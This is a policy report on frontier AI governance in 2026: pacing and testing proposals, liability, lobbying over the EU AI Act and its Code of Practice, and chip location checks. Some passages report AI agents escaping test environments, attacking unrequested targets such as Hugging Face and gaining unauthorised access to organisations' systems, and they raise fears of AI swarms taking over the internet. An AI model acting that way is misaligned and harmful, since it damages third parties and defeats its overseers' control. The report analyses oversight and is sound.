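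He says that the evidence changed in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks. The June framework therefore goes well beyond publication. Developers would publish a risk report every six months and a report on each significantly more capable model, and tell the agency about critical incidents within 15 days. They would secure their whole development environment and hire people to try to break into it. Fines would grow with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue. To stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, but the draft bill it circulated in Congress that autumn did not require evaluators to hold a licence.

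In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers also had to slow down. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with China. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

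On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Under it, the government could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A formal administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The law would also impose a waiting period before a much stronger model could help develop the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a two-part newsletter article, reports a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January.

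The shift from releases to training matters because a model can do damage before its release. Thieves can copy its weights, it can escape its developer's control, and it can speed up work on a more dangerous successor. A release ban would not prevent any of these. Parekh describes the combination of testing and pacing rules as close to a licence to train.

### How the rivals responded

*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who controls another AI developer, all agreed with the September essay within hours. Their agreement is weak evidence, because "pacing" could mean almost anything. The policy writer Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that endorsing the idea is much easier than defending any particular way of enforcing it.

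OpenAI's proposal shows how widely two supporters can differ. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh reports that they named no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November essay met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

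### Who would gain and who would lose

OpenAI gives up very little under its plan. It already submits models to CAISI, the deadline protects it from long delays, and CAISI could not overrule it. Its proposed ban on unevaluated frontier systems in government could also shut out competitors that don't work with CAISI. Either commercial interest or its stated concern for safety could explain OpenAI's support for the plan, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about its motive. The design also has a public-interest justification. OpenAI warns that CAISI needs expertise and funding before it takes on new powers, and a veto held by an office that can't yet judge models well would do harm. The training pause is better evidence of concern for safety because it delayed OpenAI's own products, though only OpenAI knows how long the pause lasted and what the company lost by it.

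Anthropic has more to lose from a veto, but it has kept asking for one since the government forced Fable 5 off the market in June. It has also asked for the veto to cover internal training, so it passes that test of sincerity.

That evidence is good but not conclusive, because the government was already intervening in releases without a formal veto. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), it also managed the launch of an OpenAI model that month, and executives at frontier companies told Politico that this improvised approach was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. As an invented example, suppose a new model brings in $20 million a day. If the government pulls one model in five from the market for two weeks, the expected cost is $56 million per model. If every model instead waits three extra days for an orderly test, the cost is $60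 million, which is nearly the same and much easier to plan for. A company that cared only about profit might therefore want a veto with published criteria, equal treatment and a right to appeal. Anthropic asked for exactly those protections two days before it lost Fable 5, so the withdrawal can't explain the original request.

Critics suspect that pacing would protect Anthropic's lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that the company would face accusations of trying to lock in its dominance. The waiting period would apply to models "with significantly greater capabilities", so it would bind the leader first and give slower rivals time to catch up. A ban on exceeding a given level of capability would instead stop the leader at that level. Its rivals would catch up, but customers would have little reason to switch. The financial tests in Anthropic's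 June framework exempt most startups, so either rule would mainly affect competition among a few large companies.

Google could wait out a delay more comfortably than Anthropic or OpenAI because it would still have advertising revenue. Musk's company, which trails the leaders, would gain from anything that slowed them. Chip makers have reason to care how development is slowed. In September Amodei floated a cap on the computation companies use for capabilities research, which would directly reduce demand for chips. In November he preferred limits on capability, which would not directly reduce that demand.

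Anthropic asks the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days but has itself adopted one of 14. A sincere company might do this, because a laboratory that waited three months alone could fall behind less careful ones and lose its influence. But a strategic company would do it too, since it would get credit for restraint while giving up much less time. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's price reflects many things.

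### Liability in place of approval

Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks that companies worried about their own models should slow down. Constantin's *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that he told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and that they should stop demanding an approval process that supersedes product liability. In his view, lawsuits and market pressure already discipline them. He also told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). His position is appealing because it needs no new agency that an industry could capture, and because it puts the burden of caution on the people who say they want it.

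However, neither company has asked for approval to replace liability. Anthropic writes that following a federal law should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption that it isn't liable. In November Amodei added that regulation should come on top of product liability, in a passage that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", a weaker commitment because it leaves room for partial ones.

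Liability also deters least when the potential damage is greatest. Suppose a careless release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and the developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. A $3 billion safeguard that removed this risk would be worth the money to the public but not to the company. Voluntary restraint has a similar weakness because, as Amodei argues, a single company that doesn't hold back can put everyone at risk.

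Even so, Anthropic supports a weaker form of liability than strict liability. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with blame divided according to fault. A developer that followed its safety framework and passed its evaluation would not be formally immune, but it would have excellent evidence that it had been careful. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The EU will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026, but it also regulates frontier models directly, so Europe is not an example of liability replacing oversight.

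Law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), respects ordinary law as Sacks does but wants much more of it. She objects that AI companies want antitrust immunity, their own regulator and preemption of state law, all of which she argues would free them from rules that bind everyone else. She compares this to Section 230, which has protected internet platforms from many lawsuits for three decades. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to reveal risks that regulators had missed, and investors won't fund a company that faces ruinous claims. She would strengthen private lawsuits and the powers of state attorneys general, and add safety laws, because an industry would find it harder to capture fifty states than one federal office.

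Teachout's description fits some companies better than others. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, would preserve state lawsuits, and now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. OpenAI does want to displace state laws on frontier risks. The argument about investors has also been tested, with a discouraging result. Amodei spent years warning the public that AI might threaten humanity, and Anthropic still sold shares to the public this autumn. Teachout could reply that investors ignored the warnings because liability is too weak, which is why she wants to strengthen it. Her case for many enforcers looks stronger after June, when one administration improvised with export controls to pull a product from the market.

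### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But he argues that Amodei's concern gives way to his commercial ambitions, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would change them if they got in its way. He is particularly critical of embedded evaluators and, like Gyges, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because no law backs the evaluators. He adds that they would work in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its employees' pay and eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the result would look less like bank supervision than like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

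Amodei answered part of this in November, when he asked Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A government power to halt Anthropic's training runs is hard to describe as self-regulation. But Karpf's worry about pay still applies, because a law could require evaluators without making their salaries competitive. So does his larger point about authorship, because a rule can bind Anthropic tightly yet reflect Anthropic's idea of which risks matter. Anthropic's four categories leave out the everyday harms that bring most people into conflict with AI companies.

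### Permission to coordinate

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much to produce or when to sell it, even for good reasons. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination on pacing would be "legally challenging" and need government support. In its blueprint, OpenAI makes a narrower request for legal certainty when developers share information about threats, incidents and testing methods. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give developers antitrust relief for coordinating on safety.

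Sacks replied that the companies wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Teachout thinks companies can already share safety information without an exemption, and that collusion would weaken the pressure of lawsuits. Their objections are much stronger against an agreement on pace than against an exchange of test results. If three laboratories agree to hold back new models for 90 days, they all save the money they would have spent racing and can keep charging for their old models. The agreement would raise their profits whether or not it made everyone safer.

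A statutory waiting period would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a private agreement. Amodei's November plan therefore needs an exemption less than his September plan did. OpenAI's shared limits are the most likely to need one, because no government would set or enforce them. Any company can also slow down alone without an exemption, as OpenAI and Anthropic did this autumn.

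### What the law allows in December 2026

No US statute requires developers to submit frontier models for government testing before release or gives an agency general power to block a model for being unsafe. The three state laws on frontier developers don't let a state stop a launch either. Federal testing remains voluntary, as does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of the AI companies signed and which encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. The government can still use export controls, as it did in June, without any of the procedures that Anthropic or OpenAI proposed.

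The FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a power to block releases among the bills that have reached a committee, since its licensed verifiers would refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. A stronger version would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Stanton reports that Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto anything the new Democratic Congress passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Ordinary state law on negligence and defective products still applies to AI developers.

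## The European Code of Practice and technical standards

EU officials already have general powers over frontier models that their American counterparts lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, order its provider to reduce a risk and impose fines. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act does not specify how, as the Center for AI Safety noted in *AI Safety Newsletter #59*. Lawmakers left the detail to a Code of Practice and a set of technical standards, both due after the Act passed. A company that failed to get its way in the Act could therefore try again to shape the rules while other people drafted these texts.

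### What a company gains by following each text

The Code covers general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and almost 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups could comment on the drafts. Model providers also had separate workshops with the experts. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the safety chapter applies only to the few whose models exceed the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

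Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the AI Act they mainly concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must treat it as meeting the duties the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

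A company can use the Code to show compliance with the AI Act, which the Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods (European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

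The fines make this advantage valuable. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €100 billion risks up to €3 billion, while one with €100 million risks up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. A small provider may therefore value legal certainty even more than a large one.

### The 2023 talks on foundation models

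The AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2021 set strict rules for high-risk uses of AI and few for other uses. This approach didn't suit models such as GPT-3, which customers could use for almost anything. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had sent EU officials a white paper in September 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on the companies that chose those uses, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023).

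OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request, and that both the Act and its own public statements had since changed (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*). In May 2023, Sam Altman had told the US Senate that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems. That position is compatible with seeking lighter EU rules for GPT-3, which was no longer among the most powerful systems. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-3, while the licence would mostly have applied to future products.

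In March 2023, the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the Act proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) says members reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month in 2023. By June, Parliament had dropped the proposal and created a separate category for foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* says OpenAI had encouraged this change. Providers of foundation models would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

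The Council of member states, Parliament and the Commission then negotiated the final text in private. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, obtained some of the companies' position papers from the Swedish government. The table compares the companies' requests with the final text.

| Company | Request | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No high-risk label for general-purpose models as such | No such label |
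| Google | Duties only for the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Strictest duties only for the most capable models, whatever their use |
| Microsoft | No references to independent experts; exemption for models not on the market | Providers may do their own evaluations; duties apply to models on the EU market |
| Mistral | Lighter duties on foundation models | Light duties below the compute threshold |
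| Aleph Alpha | Rules for applications, none for models | Rules for both |

The American companies had good commercial reasons to object. A Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that providers largely failed to meet Parliament's proposed requirements and rarely disclosed enough about their data and computing. Industry groups and companies held 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials reported in 2023. That shows unequal access, although officials may have wanted technical information that only the companies had.

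The French startup Mistral and the German startup Aleph Alpha lobbied through their governments. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) found that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Mistral had 22 employees, and its adviser Cédric O had been France's minister for digital affairs. He wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prevent European companies from building large language models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that France, Germany and Italy blocked rules on developing foundation models that autumn.

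In December, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators settled on two tiers. Every provider would have transparency duties, and providers of models above the compute threshold would also have to evaluate those models and reduce systemic risks. GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Mistral's chief executive called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder said the current version was fine.

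The two tiers gave both groups part of what they wanted. The large American companies avoided the high-risk label, and the startups got a threshold above their own size, as the compliance-gap model predicts for newcomers. But the large companies' requests don't fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, because none of them asked for strict duties that would burden Mistral. They wanted lighter duties for themselves, which is closer to Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture if the lighter rules left the public worse off. The governments also had a public reason for their position, since they wanted Europe to have its own AI companies.

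In 2022, while still a minister, Cédric O said "we need more regulation" of AI, even if that meant European rules differed from American ones. By 2023 he held shares in Mistral and opposed the rules on its models. This reversal suggests a commercial motive, although lawmakers were not yet proposing detailed duties for foundation models when he called for more regulation.

In February 2024, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Some members of the European Parliament asked whether the startup had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The timing doesn't show coordination, although it looks suspicious, and Mistral had plenty of its own reasons to oppose the rules.

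### From the first draft of the Code to the last

The Act left open whether outsiders would have to evaluate the most capable models, so the experts writing the Code had to take up that question, which Microsoft had raised in 2023. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due in May 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*) but came out in July.

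From the first draft, the experts wanted independent assessment throughout a model's life. The March draft called for an outside assessment before release unless the model was sufficiently similar to one that had already been assessed externally. The final text kept outside evaluation as the rule, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. A company can also proceed without an outside evaluator if it has searched for a qualified one and found none. The shortage of evaluators could make this second exception common. Even so, companies that sign the safety chapter accept a duty that Microsoft had helped to keep out of the Act. The duty may have required little change from OpenAI and Anthropic, since both already used outside testers.

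The Code's list of risks became shorter during drafting. The first draft named six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By March, automated research was no longer a separate item, and discrimination had moved to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final Code always requires companies to assess the other four. They must also look for further systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones they assess in full. Birhane and colleagues say that each stage diluted protections for human rights until they became optional.

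Companies pressed for a weaker text throughout the drafting. In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Kroet's (2025) *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. The list of systemic risks shrank after Meta's complaint, but the drafters had their own reason to shorten it. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models, whereas even a simple hiring program can discriminate on a large scale. Companies also did not get everything they wanted, since the Code kept outside evaluation. The evidence fits partial industry success better than industry control of the drafting.

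### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies and organisations that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's safety measures with the companies' own safety frameworks, which helps show how much each company had to change.

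| Company | Decision on the Code | Safety framework listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Version 2, April |
| Anthropic | Signed | Version 2.2, May |
| Google | Signed | Version 3.0, September |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter, July 31 | August 20 |
| Meta | Refused, July 18 | Version 1.1, July 14 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not on the list of signatories | None |

The gap between what the Code requires and what companies already did explains well why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The Code asks signatories to base development and release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks within the company. All three already had frameworks on the subject. Many of the smaller European signatories gave up even less by signing, since the safety chapter doesn't apply to models below the systemic-risk threshold.

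Meta's refusal is harder to explain, because it had updated its own framework four days earlier. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Open weights may have been part of the reason, because a developer can't easily monitor copies that other people run, although Mistral also publishes weights and it signed. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but it may have been more willing to prove its compliance another way, since it has the lawyers to do so.

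xAI's decision follows its view of each subject. It said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. Its safety framework carries a date three weeks after it signed, so it accepted the safety chapter before it had finished that version of its own policy. Google and Microsoft had also opposed copyright disclosure in 2023, yet they signed the whole Code. By then the Act already required a copyright policy and a summary of training data, so they could not have avoided those duties by refusing.

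### The committee that writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write most of the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to it, and those experts usually need an employer who will pay for their time. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society groups.

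A company majority among the people drafting the standards doesn't prove that the standards will be weak. Engineers who build AI systems know which tests are practical, and national bodies must approve the result. But companies can influence details that few outsiders will notice, such as how much error a test allows. If a standard matches a company's existing test, the company has almost nothing to change and is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A rival with an equally good but different test would have to change its method or prove that its test is adequate.

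The committee also missed its deadline. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, more than a year before most duties on high-risk systems were due to begin. If the duties had begun before the standards were ready, many companies would have had to comply without knowing what counted as compliance. Late standards can help the companies with the most work left to do, because lawmakers are reluctant to enforce a duty that nobody has defined. The delay need not have been deliberate, since standards bodies work by consensus and a company that had already prepared would gain from having the standards on time.

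### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in applying the Act to both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, and Parliament and the Council adopted the final text on July 8, 2026. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission had uncritically taken up the industry's call to simplify the Act.

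The companies got part of what they asked for. Duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Steptoe points out that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. This may be partly because those duties mostly bind large American developers, while many European firms make or use high-risk systems.

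In the recitals, lawmakers repeated the Commission's reasons for the delay. Standards and national authorities were late, so compliance was costing more than expected, and starting on time would have raised the cost further. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also presents the delay as a way to get standards to companies before the duties begin. The argument is reasonable, but lawmakers also wrote that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection, even though people who apply for jobs or loans will go 16 months without protections that the original Act promised them.

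The delay could matter for longer than that because products already on sale are exempt. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same design to private customers without meeting the requirements. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements until its maker changes it significantly. The original Act also had this exemption, but the delay gives companies more time to use it.

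Other changes were smaller. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI and need only take measures to support that knowledge. The Commission also lost its power to approve codes of practice by a formal legal act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists changes that add regulation, including new bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office gained sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

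One amendment may reduce the incentive to delay standards. The Commission had proposed that duties begin once it judged the supporting standards ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers made those dates fixed instead, so late standards will not automatically postpone the duties again. Companies could still ask for another delay.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after developers' duties began. It started with a team of 38, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies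 that depend on a general-purpose model can therefore report its developer, which gives the office evidence from firms with different commercial interests.

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Many developers had published little or nothing about their training data. Companies that ignore repeated requests can face fines.

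In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that this first round included information requests to two signatories of the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned an OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

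*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and a model can escape during that period. In 2023, Microsoft asked for an exemption for models not on the market, though nothing shows that its request produced the final wording. The Code's safety commitments cover a model's whole life, including its development. If the Commission can rely on them, it may have a stronger case against OpenAI and Anthropic than against a company that refused to sign.

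## Which safety mechanisms go unbuilt, and why

Safety mechanisms are sometimes missing because companies wanted it that way, but they can also be missing because nobody knows how to make them work, no agency could run them, or few voters have heard of them. Gaps such as the AI Act's uncertain coverage of models that escape during testing therefore aren't proof that companies wanted them.

### A test for blaming commercial interest

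Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with a policy that moved away from the public interest. A mechanism that doesn't exist needs a slightly different test. Commercial interest is a good explanation for its absence if four conditions hold:

- The mechanism works with current techniques, at a reasonable cost for the safety it provides.
- Named companies opposed it, or ignored it when they could easily have adopted it.
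- The record shows that lawmakers or companies dropped, weakened or delayed it.
- Rival explanations fail. The main ones are missing techniques, a government without the capacity to run the mechanism, a lack of public demand, and real harm to innovation.

The last condition is usually the hardest to meet. California's legislators removed audits from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, but the shortage of qualified auditors was also a reason to wait. Silence is weaker evidence than opposition, because a company that ignores an idea may just have other priorities. The test will also miss some real cases, such as when a company privately persuades an official never to propose a rule, because there is no draft to use as evidence that anyone weakened it.

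### Location checks on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a buyer in a permitted country can ship them there. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, a member of the Senate Banking Committee cited federal cases that allege the diversion of $510 million worth of servers and the export or attempted export of $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces these controls, has so few resources that stopping smugglers has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

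Location checks would help BIS decide where to look. In the most promising version, a server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds for the round trip. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. They can also take the chip offline, and although the missing reply wouldn't prove anything, it would give an inspector a reason to visit.

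*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared this method with others, including inventory software and video inspections. It found that timed replies, backed by physical inspections, were the most robust and feasible approach, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But the researchers also found significant shortcomings, which they thought policymakers had given too little attention.

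Congress has been considering the idea since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In August, days after Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, the company publicly objected to backdoors and to kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It argued that such secret access is always a dangerous vulnerability (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

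The bill didn't require a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that rules out any such requirement. But Nvidia's worry had some basis. Before the bill's introduction, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, who later cosponsored it, planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Some policy experts also warned that location tracking could lead to more intrusive controls.

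Nvidia then built its own location software. In December 2025 it described a tool that could report which country its processors were in, though customers could choose whether to install it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). Nvidia presents the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for data centres to find overheating chips and misconfigured software.

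Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, recalls Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both statements can be honest, because software that locates a willing customer's chips might not withstand a determined smuggler. But if Foster's account is right, Nvidia let its association express a doubt that its own engineers did not share.

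The bill became weaker during this time. The version Cotton introduced gave exporters 180 days to fit chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. By March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement, which companies could meet with periodic audits instead of timed replies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadline but offers no evidence. Rehman also makes a good practical objection to the word "periodic", since smugglers can move chips before an inspection they expect. However, the added flexibility has independent support from CSET, which recommends letting companies try different methods first so that regulators can see which work.

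Nvidia's position changed as Congress came closer to acting. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS will be able to use the results in audits, according to IANS (2026, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*). Three days later, Huang told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

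On the same day, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His approval was the last the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress could still drop the Act from the defence bill. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a different chip bill from the defence legislation.

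Location checks meet the first two conditions of the test. The technique works within limits, and the chip industry opposed a mandate after its largest member had built something similar. The third condition is partly met, since the bill took more than 18 months to get this far and lost some of its urgency. But many bills take longer with no opposition, and Nvidia had reasons to object beyond its costs, because foreign customers might distrust chips that report to American officials. Commercial interest probably delayed and helped loosen location checks, but it has not prevented them.

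The new requirement would also leave Nvidia with little to do if the Commerce Department accepted Fleet Intelligence as proof of compliance, while rival chip makers would need tools of their own. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers that check chips, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would also stop Nvidia from being the main judge of whether its customers are smuggling. Companies that support the bill have commercial interests too. GeoComply, which sells location technology, co-wrote a report in favour of the bill with ASF, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*.

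### Models used only inside a company

A laboratory might finish a model in January, use it internally to write code and run experiments, and put it on sale in June. If the government tested the model 30 days before release, the test would take place in May, after the company had been using the model for four months. By then, the model might have escaped or helped to build a more dangerous successor.

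California's SB 53 already requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover the catastrophic risks of internal model use, and requires the developers to send summaries of any assessments they make of those risks to the state. No American law limits internal use, for example by requiring an outside check or a waiting period before a company starts using a new model.

Companies' positions on limits for models used only internally vary. Microsoft's 2023 request to EU negotiators would have exempted models kept off the market. OpenAI's proposed government test comes before release, so it wouldn't cover models that are never released. Anthropic's own compliance framework doesn't bind it on internal models, but its chief executive wants the government to be able to stop dangerous internal use.

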